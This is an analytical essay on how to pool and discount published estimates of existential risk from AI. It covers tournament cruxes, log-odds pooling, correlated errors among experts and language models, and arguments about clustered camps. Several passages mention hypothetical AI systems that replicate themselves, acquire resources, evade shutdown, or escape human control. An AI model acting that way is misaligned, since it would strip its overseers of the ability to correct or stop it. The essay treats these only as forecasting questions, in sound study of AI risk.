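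The two groups agreed more about AI in general than their headline figures suggest. Both put the chance that AI would outperform people in most economically relevant fields by 2100 at around 90%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of severe outcomes within the next thousand years, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in wellbeing. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans in 2450 as the main force shaping the future, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Several sceptics called their own estimates alarmingly high, so their 0.12% figure does not mean they think AI is safe.

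### What would change their minds

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They turned the most promising into 33 questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes, plus four for longer study. For each one, participants estimated how likely it was and what they would then think about the risk of catastrophe. The table gives medians for some of the questions that resolve by 2030. (Each figure may come from a different person, so the rows need not be consistent with a single set of beliefs.)

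| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk estimate if yes / if no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Computing power needed for top performance in a major AI field falls a hundredfold in a month | 15% | 2% | 32% / 23% | 0.3% / 0.1% |
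| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics cared most about superforecasters, and the concerned group about the five alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, Nate Soares and Neel Nanda. The median sceptic would not have changed their estimate at all if those five had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated a change of mind as a sign that new evidence had appeared, though they couldn't rule out that participants were simply deferring.

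Either way, these answers show dependence within each camp in advance. If three well-known researchers halved their estimates and dozens of concerned people followed, a head count would show dozens of revisions, though perhaps only three people had assessed the new evidence. The same caution applies if superforecasters' estimates rise together.

The first question in the table was the best for bringing the groups closer. It is about tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. This is the crux mentioned earlier, and resolving it would narrow the gap by only about one point on average. Most of that would come from concerned participants worrying less if evaluators found nothing, because the sceptics thought a positive finding so unlikely.

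These conditional estimates are unreliable. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said that two AI disasters with growing numbers of deaths would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe to 37%. When participants spent about an hour on the question, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. Concerned participants had also often expected new AI policies to make little difference, yet some lowered their estimates within weeks because policymakers were taking more interest.

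### How the expert panel changed its forecasts

Both groups seem to have changed their views more in response to news than to debate, at least on a different question. In Wave 8 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute repeated a question it had first asked in summer 2025. Panel members estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale places credit cards at Level 7 (technologies of the decade), electricity at Level 8 (technologies of the century), agriculture at Level 9, and the rise of humans at Level 10.

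The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. Experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them shrank from 0.36 to 0.17. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

The groups moved together on average, but individuals moved in different directions. Among participants, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one.

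Both groups had seen the same nine months of AI news, so a reader should count that news only once. The larger rise among superforecasters fits the 2022 results, in which they underestimated AI progress more than experts did.

Superforecasters no longer predict slower AI progress than experts on every question. In 2026 their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts, and they expected AGI in 2047, compared with 2050. An outsider therefore can't correct superforecasters' estimates by assuming they always predict slower progress than experts do. The tournament and the panel had different members, so the shift doesn't prove that individuals changed their minds.

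Both groups may have been too cautious again. They predicted that by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% success would take a skilled person about three and a half hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could already manage tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The figure had been only 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and many people had probably answered before the new result.

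All this concerns AI's impact and capabilities, not the risk of catastrophe. Electricity is at Level 8 and did not threaten humanity's survival, so two groups can come to agree on AI's level and still disagree about its risk.

### From benchmarks to catastrophe

Most research on forecasting skill covers questions that resolve within two years, and there is little evidence about longer periods. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) looked for any topics on which long-range geopolitical forecasters had a reasonable chance of success. On some questions, experts forecasting 25 years ahead were more accurate than simple base rates, though much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead. Those questions concerned slow changes in world politics, which are easier to compare with the past than the arrival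 of AI more capable than people.

The risk of catastrophe also depends on more than how fast AI improves, so a forecaster could predict every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about the other factors. The sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 project both thought very capable AI was likely this century, yet their median estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. They disagreed about what goals AI systems would have, how soon those systems could overpower people, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

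Ordinary accuracy scores are also insensitive to errors in small probabilities. Suppose the right estimate for some disaster is 3% and a forecaster says 0.38%, understating the risk eightfold. Under a squared-error rule, this error raises the expected penalty by only 0.0007 points. Saying 45% when the right answer is 50% raises it by 0.0025, more than three times as much.

The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result would favour the experts' forecasts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it would favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to 1. Other questions cover US spending on computer research, employment in rich countries and the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services.

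The METR question from the 2023 project is a better test of the two camps because it concerns dangerous behaviour. If evaluators find the three abilities by the end of 2030, the result will favour the concerned group's forecast by 25 to 1. If they don't, it will favour the sceptics' by about 1.3 to 1. Even finding them would support only the claim that AI can develop such abilities, and people would still have to judge how likely those abilities are to lead to catastrophe.

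Economic growth is a less useful sign of catastrophe risk than many people assume. The concerned group gave a 43% chance to a year of global growth above 15% by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. But of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Some argued that an economy could grow that fast only if people had learned to control powerful AI. Neither group's median estimate depended on whether US growth averages 4% a year up to 2030.

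The 2030 results will also provide a better test of dependence. Researchers will be able to check whether people whose errors moved together on the questions that resolved by 2025 also made similar errors over eight years, and whether superforecasters and experts again missed in the same direction. If those correlations are stable, an outsider can use them to choose a starting value for ρ instead of guessing, though only for events whose outcomes are known by 2030.

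## Pooling published estimates under different assumptions

The calculation below uses published survey figures to show how much a pooled estimate depends on the choices described so far. It is only an illustration, because the three groups answered different questions at different times.

| Group | People | Date | Outcome | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security | 59 | February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
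| AI researchers in the 2023 survey | 1,321 | October 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment caused by AI, with no deadline | 5% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 88 | October 2022 | AI causes extinction or cuts the population below 5,000 by 2100 | 0.38% |

The superforecasters' median and group size come from an overview that Rose Hadshar wrote with the tournament's organisers. The calculation uses each group's median because the geometric mean of odds can't be computed from the raw answers. Some researchers answered 0% and others 100%, which are minus and plus infinity in log odds.

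### From three medians to one number

In log odds, the three medians are −1.099, −2.944 and −5.569. With one vote per person, the pooled log odds are

[59 × (−1.099) + 1,321 × (−2.944) + 88 × (−5.569)] / 1,468 = −3.03,

which is a probability of 4.6%. The researchers have 90% of the votes, so the result is close to their own 5%. With one vote per group, the pooled log odds are the plain average of the three figures, −3.20, and the probability is 3.9%.

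Weighting by effective numbers requires a value of ρ for each group. Suppose it is 0.4 for all three, close to the average Cooke found in his expert panels. The formula n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] then gives 59/24.2 = 2.44 independent opinions for the summit, 1,321/529 = 2.50 for the researchers and 88/35.8 = 2.46 for the superforecasters. The pooled estimate is again 3.9%.

A reader might instead guess that summit attendees, many of whom know one another, have a ρ of 0.8, that the scattered researchers have 0.2 and that the superforecasters have 0.4. The groups are then worth 1.24, 4.98 and 2.46 opinions, and the pooled log odds are

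[1.24 × (−1.099) + 4.98 × (−2.944) + 2.46 × (−5.569)] / 8.69 = −3.42,

or 3.2%. These weights are the best ones only if everybody is equally accurate and the groups' errors are unrelated to one another. The table adds the arithmetic mean for each set of weights, and two more sets of guesses about ρ.

| Weighting | Summit / researchers / superforecasters | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
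| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One vote per person | 4% / 90% / 6% | 4.6% | 5.5% |
| One vote per group | 33% / 33% / 33% | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| Effective numbers, ρ = 0.4 for all | 33% / 34% / 33% | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| Effective numbers, ρ = 0.8, 0.2, 0.4 | 14% / 57% / 28% | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| Effective numbers, ρ = 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 | 15% / 29% / 56% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| Effective numbers, ρ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 | 56% / 30% / 15% | 9.1% | 15.4% |

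If ρ is 0.4 in every group, the researchers get almost the same weight as the summit attendees despite outnumbering them 22 to 1, because both groups are close to the ceiling of 2.5 independent opinions. All 1,468 people together count as about 7.4 independent opinions. Group size would matter more if ρ were very low, but even at 0.01 the researchers would get only 52% of the weight. Giving each group one vote is therefore a good shortcut if the groups are large, separate and about equally dependent.

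When ρ is the same for every group, correcting for dependence changes the pooled estimate less than switching the pooling rule does. Replacing one vote per person with effective numbers lowers the geometric mean of odds from 4.6% to 3.9%. Switching to the arithmetic mean then raises the estimate to 10.1%.

This doesn't hold if the reader can choose a separate ρ for each group. The last two rows use the same three values and differ only in which group gets which value. Assigning 0.8 to the worried group and 0.2 to the sceptical one gives 1.6%, while the reverse gives 9.1%. The weighted median is even less stable, because it jumps to whichever group holds more than half the weight. It is 5% in the first four rows, 0.38% in the fifth and 25% in the sixth.

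### Choosing between the two means

As in the earlier example with three people, the highest estimate accounts for most of the arithmetic mean. With one vote per group, the summit's estimate contributes 8.3 of the mean's 10.1 percentage points.

The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one of the groups has the right probability and the reader thinks each group is equally likely to be the one. The chance of catastrophe is then a third of 25% plus a third of 5% plus a third of 0.38%. The geometric mean of odds is a better choice if all three medians are noisy estimates of the same number, with errors as likely to double the odds as to halve them. The effective-number weights also assume noisy estimates of this kind.

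The camps in the dispute over AI catastrophe disagree partly over whether one argument is sound. If that is their main disagreement, the arithmetic mean of their estimates seems closer to the truth, but each camp's weight should be the probability that it is right about the argument. The effective number of independent opinions can't provide these weights, because it is a count of opinions that takes their accuracy as given.

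Forecasting records could show which rule works better, but there is little evidence on rare events. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven 2026) pooled probabilities from 15 language models and scored them on 94 prediction-market questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. The arithmetic mean had an average squared error of 0.313 and the median 0.343, and the geometric mean of odds did worse than both. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the models were badly overconfident, and the geometric mean of odds gives confident answers more influence. Almost half of the events happened, so the result is weak evidence about how to pool estimates of 0.38% and 25%.

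### How the survey questions affect the result

The groups' estimates differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. The summit's question did not mention AI, so its 25% includes nuclear war and pandemics. The superforecasters were asked about the narrowest outcome of the three. If we replace their estimate with their median for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, 2.13%, the geometric mean of odds with equal weight per group rises from 3.9% to 6.8%. The arithmetic mean rises only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

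The researchers' figure is also one of several from the AI Impacts survey. Another version of the extinction question had a median of 10%, and using it raises the geometric mean of odds to 5.0%. The result also depends on whether each group is summarized by its median or its mean. The summit's mean was 34% and the researchers' was 16.2%. If these means replace the medians and the superforecasters stay at 0.38%, the geometric mean of odds is 6.8% and the arithmetic mean is 16.9%.

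Low estimates may be especially sensitive to the answer format. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament results pointed to a survey of the public in which people who answered in odds gave extinction estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee, speaking personally, replied that superforecasters are used to probabilities and that most of the experts already had views, so the effect on them was probably smaller. If answering in odds had lowered the superforecasters' median only tenfold, to 0.038%, the geometric mean of odds would still fall from 3.9% to 1.8%.

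A reader could also use only the 16 superforecasters who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts. Their median for extinction from AI was 0.088%, and using it in place of the figure for all 88 superforecasters gives a geometric mean of odds of 2.4%. As explained earlier, though, skill at predicting other participants' forecasts is weak evidence that they are right about AI.

### Dropping or splitting a camp

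The calculation so far assumes three groups. The next table still gives each group one vote but changes the list of groups. Each split assumes that both halves have the original group's median.

| Change | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| Drop the summit attendees | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Drop the researchers | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Drop the superforecasters | 11.7% | 15.0% |
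| Split the summit attendees in two | 6.4% | 13.8% |
| Split the researchers in two | 4.2% | 8.8% |
| Split the superforecasters in two | 2.2% | 7.7% |

Dropping either of the outer groups changes the geometric mean of odds by a factor of about three. The splits have smaller effects, but they should have none, because they add no people or evidence. Splitting is still easy to justify, since the summit's critics named several schools of thought within the existential risk field, and only a minority of the researchers have thought about the subject extensively.

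Effective numbers still overcount opinions if the reader treats correlated camps as unrelated. If the errors of any two of 88 superforecasters correlate at ρ = 0.4, the whole group is equivalent to 2.46 independent opinions. Each half of 44 is equivalent to 2.42, so counting the halves separately gives 4.84. That total is right only if errors in one half are uncorrelated with errors in the other. Counting camps separately therefore assumes that the correlation between them is zero.

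A reader can avoid that assumption by allowing for some correlation between groups. Suppose ρ is 0.4 within each group and the errors of summit attendees and researchers correlate at 0.2, perhaps because both work in AI. The best weights for large groups are then 29% for each of these two and 43% for the superforecasters, and the pooled estimate is 2.8%. If the researchers and superforecasters are the correlated pair instead, perhaps because both answered before most of the recent progress in AI, the summit attendees get the 43% weight and the pooled estimate is 5.2%.

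The lines between camps can be arbitrary, as the tournament's AI experts illustrate. The 29 experts gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100. Counting them as a fourth camp with its own vote brings the geometric mean of odds to 3.7%. But they forecast alongside the superforecasters for four months, they work in the same field as the surveyed researchers, and many of them had links to effective altruism, as many summit attendees presumably do. If they instead share one of the existing votes equally with another group, the result is 5.4% when that group is the superforecasters, 3.6% when it is the researchers and 2.7% when it is the summit attendees. The results differ because the same 3% raises the lowest estimate in the first case and lowers the highest in the last.

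Someone who pools estimates this way should choose the camps before looking at the results, or publish the answer for several plausible lists.

### A survey of 241 language models

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) reports estimates from 241 language models from 33 developers. Kauk asked them the same question that the 1,321 researchers had answered, word for word. Without web access, each model gave a probability, a 90% interval and a short explanation, and chose the most likely of four causes. Kauk queried each model five times at every reasoning setting it offers, all on one day, for about $35 in total.

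At their default settings, the models had a median estimate of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%. The middle 90% of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23.0 for the researchers. Averaging each model's five runs removed some random variation, but not enough to explain the difference. Judging by how much repeated answers varied, single runs would have had a standard deviation of roughly 6 points.

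More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% at the cheap end of the price range to 13.2% at the expensive end. Newer models agreed more closely with each other but did not give higher estimates. The standard deviation was 3.4 points for models released since March 2026 and 5.5 for older ones. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates, though it raised the upper end of the models' intervals. In 88% of answers, the most likely cause was loss of control over AI.

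Counted individually, these answers would form the most united body of opinion on the subject. Kauk warns against counting them this way because they probably reflect the models' training data, including published expert polls, and the developers' choices in aligning the models. Surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the explanations. This is a rough guide to how much the answers depend on expert opinion, since an explanation can mention experts who didn't influence the answer, or repeat a figure from the training data without naming its source.

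### Why 241 answers are far fewer than 241 opinions

The 33 developers supplied about seven models each on average, so many of the 241 are closely related. Models from different companies also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. Errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed. The closer agreement among Kauk's newer models fits this pattern, so a reader shouldn't take it as growing certainty about the risk.

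Forecasting questions are a closer comparison than exam questions. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events whose outcomes were known. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, and at 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. All three also overestimated how often events happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning on human feedback, and similar architectures as possible causes.

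That correlation probably overstates how much the models depend on one another because, as with the economists who missed the pandemic, some outcomes would have surprised independent forecasters too.

Other studies give a range of values for ρ, which the formula converts into effective numbers for 241 models.

| Study | Task | Error correlation | What 241 such models would be worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
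| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | Judging how two sentences relate | 0.39 | 2.5 opinions |
| Spiro | Forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.3 opinions |
| *Unanimously Bullish* | Predicting share prices | 0.96 | 1.04 opinions |

In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), the majority of three models was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% if their errors had been independent. Even if the correlation between errors were only 0.1, far below any of the observed correlations, 241 models would be worth fewer than ten independent opinions.

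Choosing one model per company doesn't make the models' errors independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the three most similar pairs of judges all came from different developers. Keeping only the best judge from each of seven families reduced the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

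The knowledge of such a group is also hard to recover by voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that erred on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

A low effective number doesn't show how often all the models fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) shows that different patterns of joint failure can produce the same pairwise correlations. All the models failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about two and a half times the rate predicted by a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations. A set of science questions showed no sign of such common failures. Nobody can tell which of these cases the question about AI catastrophe resembles.

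### Adding the models to the pool

Giving the language models one vote as a fourth camp raises the geometric mean of odds from 3.9% to 5.0%. Having them share the researchers' vote raises it to 4.4%. Both options may give the models too much weight. To the extent that the models repeat published human estimates already in the pool, including them counts those estimates twice, and the models should get no weight.

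Language models' estimates may deserve some weight because a model has read far more of the arguments than most survey respondents have, and could in principle weigh them better than a poll does. Kauk thinks the higher estimates from expensive models suggest that these models do more than average human opinion, but notes that price is an imperfect measure of capability. Spiro offers some evidence against treating the models as a separate source. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters overestimated and underestimated in much the same subject areas as the models later did. The models may have learned these biases from human writing. The comparison covered only five subject areas, so it is weak evidence.

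Human answers could also come to depend on language models, as people consult them before answering surveys. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The site's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than their movement towards the true outcomes would explain. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models and so had little reason to copy them, but respondents to a general survey might copy them more.

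Adding more models of the same kind would barely help. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) searched for the best team of five forecasts from five models on 113 questions. Removing Grok 4 from the best team reduced accuracy the most, although it was third best on its own, because its forecasts resembled the others' least. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro had almost no effect. Douven likewise found that a trained pooling rule gave larger weights, positive or negative, to models with unusual errors, and that a model's own accuracy hardly affected the size of its weight.

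A model that had never seen anyone's estimate of AI catastrophe risk would be a useful addition. Kauk proposes testing whether models' answers persist when developers withhold published estimates from training. If such a model still produced an estimate of 10%, that figure could not have been copied from polls, though the model would have learned the arguments from the same human authors.

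## Whether outsiders should discount a tightly clustered camp

In the pooled estimates above, the same three medians gave results from 1.6% to 9.1%, according to which camp the reader thought most dependent. Most people never do such a calculation, and discount a camp when they hear that everybody worried about AI knows everybody else, or that the sceptics all repeat one argument. Discounting a camp can mean counting its members as fewer voices, thinking each member less reliable, or moving towards the opposite view. People often treat a reason for one of these as a reason for all three.

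The earlier example, in which everyone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 1% to 5%, shows how much the three differ. The reader in this table also starts at 1%.

| What the reader concludes about the camp | Combined likelihood ratio | Reader's new probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is worth two independent opinions | 27 | 22% |
| It is worth one opinion | 5.2 | 5% |
| It is worth one opinion, and its members' evidence is half as strong (in log odds) as they think | 2.3 | 2.3% |
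| Its members would hold this view whether or not it was true | 1 | 1% |
| Its members are twice as likely to hold this view if it is false | 0.5 | 0.5% |

As explained earlier, dependence alone never justifies going below 5%. Going lower requires evidence that the camp is unreliable, for example that its members would have become worried whatever they had read. To go below 1%, the reader must believe that the camp's agreement counts against its own view, which is rarely true even of biased groups. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) gives the example of drug companies, which want favourable results but can get them more easily when a drug works, so their results are still some evidence for the drug.

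### The case for discounting

People tend to overcount shared sources even after someone explains exactly how the sources overlap. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked participants, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced a separate noisy estimate centred on the true number. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and three averages: A with B, A with C, and A with D. Doubling each average and subtracting A's estimate gives the estimates from B, C and D, so both groups had the same information.

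In one task the true number was 88, and the computers gave 122, 90, 68 and 5, which average 71. The second group saw 122, 106, 95 and 64. Averaging those figures gives 97, because A's estimate of 122 has 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. The median answer was 71 in the first group and 87.5 in the second.

The two groups' answers differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks, and the errors cost the second group almost half of what participants typically earned for accuracy. Tripling the payments made people spend longer on the tasks but did not reduce the bias. Enke and Zimmermann report a median of 0.68 for the second group on a scale from 0 (full correction for the overlap) to 1 (no correction), though two slightly different versions of the experiment gave 0.24 and 0.39. Most people were near one end of the scale or the other.

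The arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. With only two computers and one average, the median fell to 0. Most participants gave the right answer when they worked with both the overlapping and the separate estimates, which made the difference obvious. Readers of AI risk estimates are in a worse position than any of these participants, because they have no diagram showing who learned what from whom.

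This is good evidence for counting a camp as fewer voices. It doesn't show whether the camp is too worried or too relaxed, since double-counting exaggerates support for the shared source's view, whatever that view is. Readers who count one sceptical argument repeated in five newspapers as five arguments make the same mistake as readers who do this with one worried researcher's argument repeated in five podcasts.

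In 2023 Nuño Sempere, a member of the Samotsvety forecasting team, explained why he was uneasy about the reliability of very high estimates of AI risk. He thinks a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments for worry, while no community has put the same effort into arguments against it. One of his fellow forecasters compares this with religion, where full-time Christian apologists far outnumber full-time anti-apologists, so the published arguments look lopsided even to a fair-minded reader. Someone who thinks the case for AI risk is nonsense will usually work on something else rather than spend years refuting it.

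Suppose there are 20 equally strong considerations on each side. The worried community finds 15 of its 20, and the critics, working part-time, find five of theirs. If each consideration changes the odds by a factor of 1.2, a reader who weighs everything in print will multiply the odds of catastrophe by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. That raises a 5% probability to about 25%, only because one side searched harder.

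A commenter on Sempere's post reasonably replied that the field is now old, and that extra effort matters much less for finding the thousandth argument than the tenth. In the example, once the two sides have found 19 and 16 considerations, the imbalance raises 5% to only 8%. The commenter also thought that critics had put in more effort overall, though of a shallower kind.

Sempere describes a subtler problem with how newcomers meet the arguments. He has heard worried people say that each newcomer rejects the case for a different reason, so they can persuade anybody, but only one person at a time. Suppose ten newcomers have ten unrelated objections, any of which would defeat the case if it were right. An insider who correctly gives each objection a 20% chance of being right can win every conversation, but the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. This calculation overstates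 the case against the worried camp, because few single objections would defeat every route to catastrophe, but a community that answers critics one by one could easily miss how strong their objections are when combined.

He also suspects social pressure, because people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many worried researchers live, often raise their estimates. Taking people out of their normal surroundings makes them more receptive to many beliefs, true and false, so their change of mind would be weak evidence. The same commenter replied that pressure in the rest of society pushes estimates down, because the idea of AI killing everyone sounds like science fiction. Both may be right, in which case a third person learns little from either a Bay Area resident's worry or an outsider's dismissal.

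Sempere admits he was partly arguing against a view he had absorbed between 2016 and 2019 that perhaps nobody still held. He thinks risk estimates of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes are probably wrong. But his own estimate was around 10%, no lower than the medians in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Another commenter, who works at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said worries like his were part of why they had already lowered their own estimate to near 5%. An outsider who discounts that 5% for the same reasons would be applying the same correction twice.

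Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, want governments to ignore estimates of AI extinction risk altogether. Forecasters can justify a probability with past cases, as car insurers do, or with a trusted model, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts. They have neither for AI extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor consider the estimates guesses.

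A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much either, because it can take a huge number of questions to expose someone who overstates small probabilities. Imagine that forecaster F always gives the true probability, and that G does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and never by more than a percentage point. The number of questions needed to show reliably that F is better grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ under a logarithmic scoring rule and 1/ε⁶ under squared error, where ε is G's floor. For a 1% floor, that is about 100 million and a trillion questions, respectively.

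A forecaster could greatly overstate tiny risks without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor add that understating them is easier to catch, because the logarithmic rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that happens. That is true of 0%, but the asymmetry is small for ordinary errors. Under that rule, the expected penalty for saying 0.1% when the right answer is 1% is about twice the penalty for saying 1% when the right answer is 0.1%. Squared error penalizes the two mistakes equally. Their argument therefore leaves the superforecasters' 0.38% almost as untested as the concerned group's 25%.

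They also list reasons to expect estimates that are too high. People become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause, and the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. In a footnote, they set aside the reasons to expect estimates that are too low, which they find less persuasive. They argue that people who want governments to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. That principle is defensible for governments, but a reader who wants to know the probability has to look for bias in both directions.

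The sceptical argument also spreads from person to person. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and quotes Narayanan and Kapoor for the claim that forecasters have no special knowledge, so someone who reads both pieces has read the same argument twice. Shendruk says that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's. That is too strong as a general claim, because tournament participants did far better than educated members of the public on questions with known answers. She also changes Evan Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030".

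Lewis reaches a cautious position through a different argument. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, who is equally competent and has the same evidence, is 40% sure. An outsider who knows nothing about trees should say 60%. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, because neither has any reason to think the other is the one who is mistaken. In general, he thinks people should give their own view no more weight than the view of any other equally competent person.

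Lewis then considers a field that has split into camps, such as macroeconomics. An outsider who sees equally able experts on both sides can't tell which camp is right. If another amateur studies the subject for a few months and joins one camp, the outsider has hardly any reason to change their mind, and Lewis says the same holds if you are that amateur. On this view, a reader who spends a few weekends on AI risk and comes away convinced, in either direction, has learned very little about who is right.

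Lewis, who is close to the effective altruism and rationalist communities, also criticises them. He says they urge independence from outside experts while deferring heavily to a few "thought leaders" of their own. He wrote this in 2017, but it fits the 2022 survey in which forum users named the same handful of people as their sources on AI timelines. This is another reason to count those communities as fewer independent voices than they have members.

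Lewis's method gives little support to anyone who wants to dismiss safety researchers. He asks people who explain away experts as biased, "How are you better?" An outsider may have the same bias as the experts and know less. Even if groupthink makes safety researchers unreliable, someone who has read one sceptical article isn't necessarily more reliable.

### The case against discounting

People can cluster because they examined the same good argument. Mathematicians who check a correct proof all agree, and nobody discounts them for it. The forecaster who compared AI risk with Christian apologetics conceded that the defenders of evolution had also compiled one-sided collections of answers to creationists. Since a true view can also have a one-sided literature, an outsider needs further evidence, such as whether people who learn more tend to move towards one side.

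Some people became worried about AI risk after studying it. In the talk *Will AI end everything?*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts recalls that on her first day in America, in 2008, a stranger who was hosting her explained AI risk and urged her to work on it. She wasn't convinced, but she spent years thinking about it and now runs the best-known survey on the subject. Michael Nielsen writes in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that he set aside a few weeks to decide what he thought and needed several months. Cases like these count against the idea that people simply pick up their concern from friends, though outsiders hear about them because the people involved chose to write or speak about AI risk.

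In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes in unusual detail how his approach to the question changed as an outsider. Until recently he worried more about climate change, although he knew that many very intelligent people were more afraid of AI. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky that was never released. Gowers thinks this was probably because he had offered little beyond "layer-1" arguments, the first objections that come to mind, which informed people answered long ago.

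In 2026 another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, won a Fields Medal and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He asked Gowers to join the advisory panel of his new institute. Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, and decided he should now read the arguments himself. He had been putting this off, partly because he feared coming to believe something that would demand a lot of him. He says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position, but he hopes to nudge readers towards taking the problem seriously.

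Other people's testimony gave Gowers a reason to look into the issue, and he then relied on the arguments. An outsider can give his judgement some weight, since he began unconvinced, had a motive to stay that way, and wasn't persuaded by three hours with one of the camp's leading figures. But he is checking the camp's argument, and his post draws mainly on a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He says he finds it hard to separate his own thoughts from what he has read. His view is therefore relevant to whether the argument holds up under careful reading, but much less so to whether its untestable premises are true.

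Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* attacks the idea of deferring to the balance of opinion, which he calls "modest epistemology". He argues that applying it consistently has absurd results, because people would have to give a substantial probability to the existence of God and to being as deluded as a patient on a psychiatric ward.

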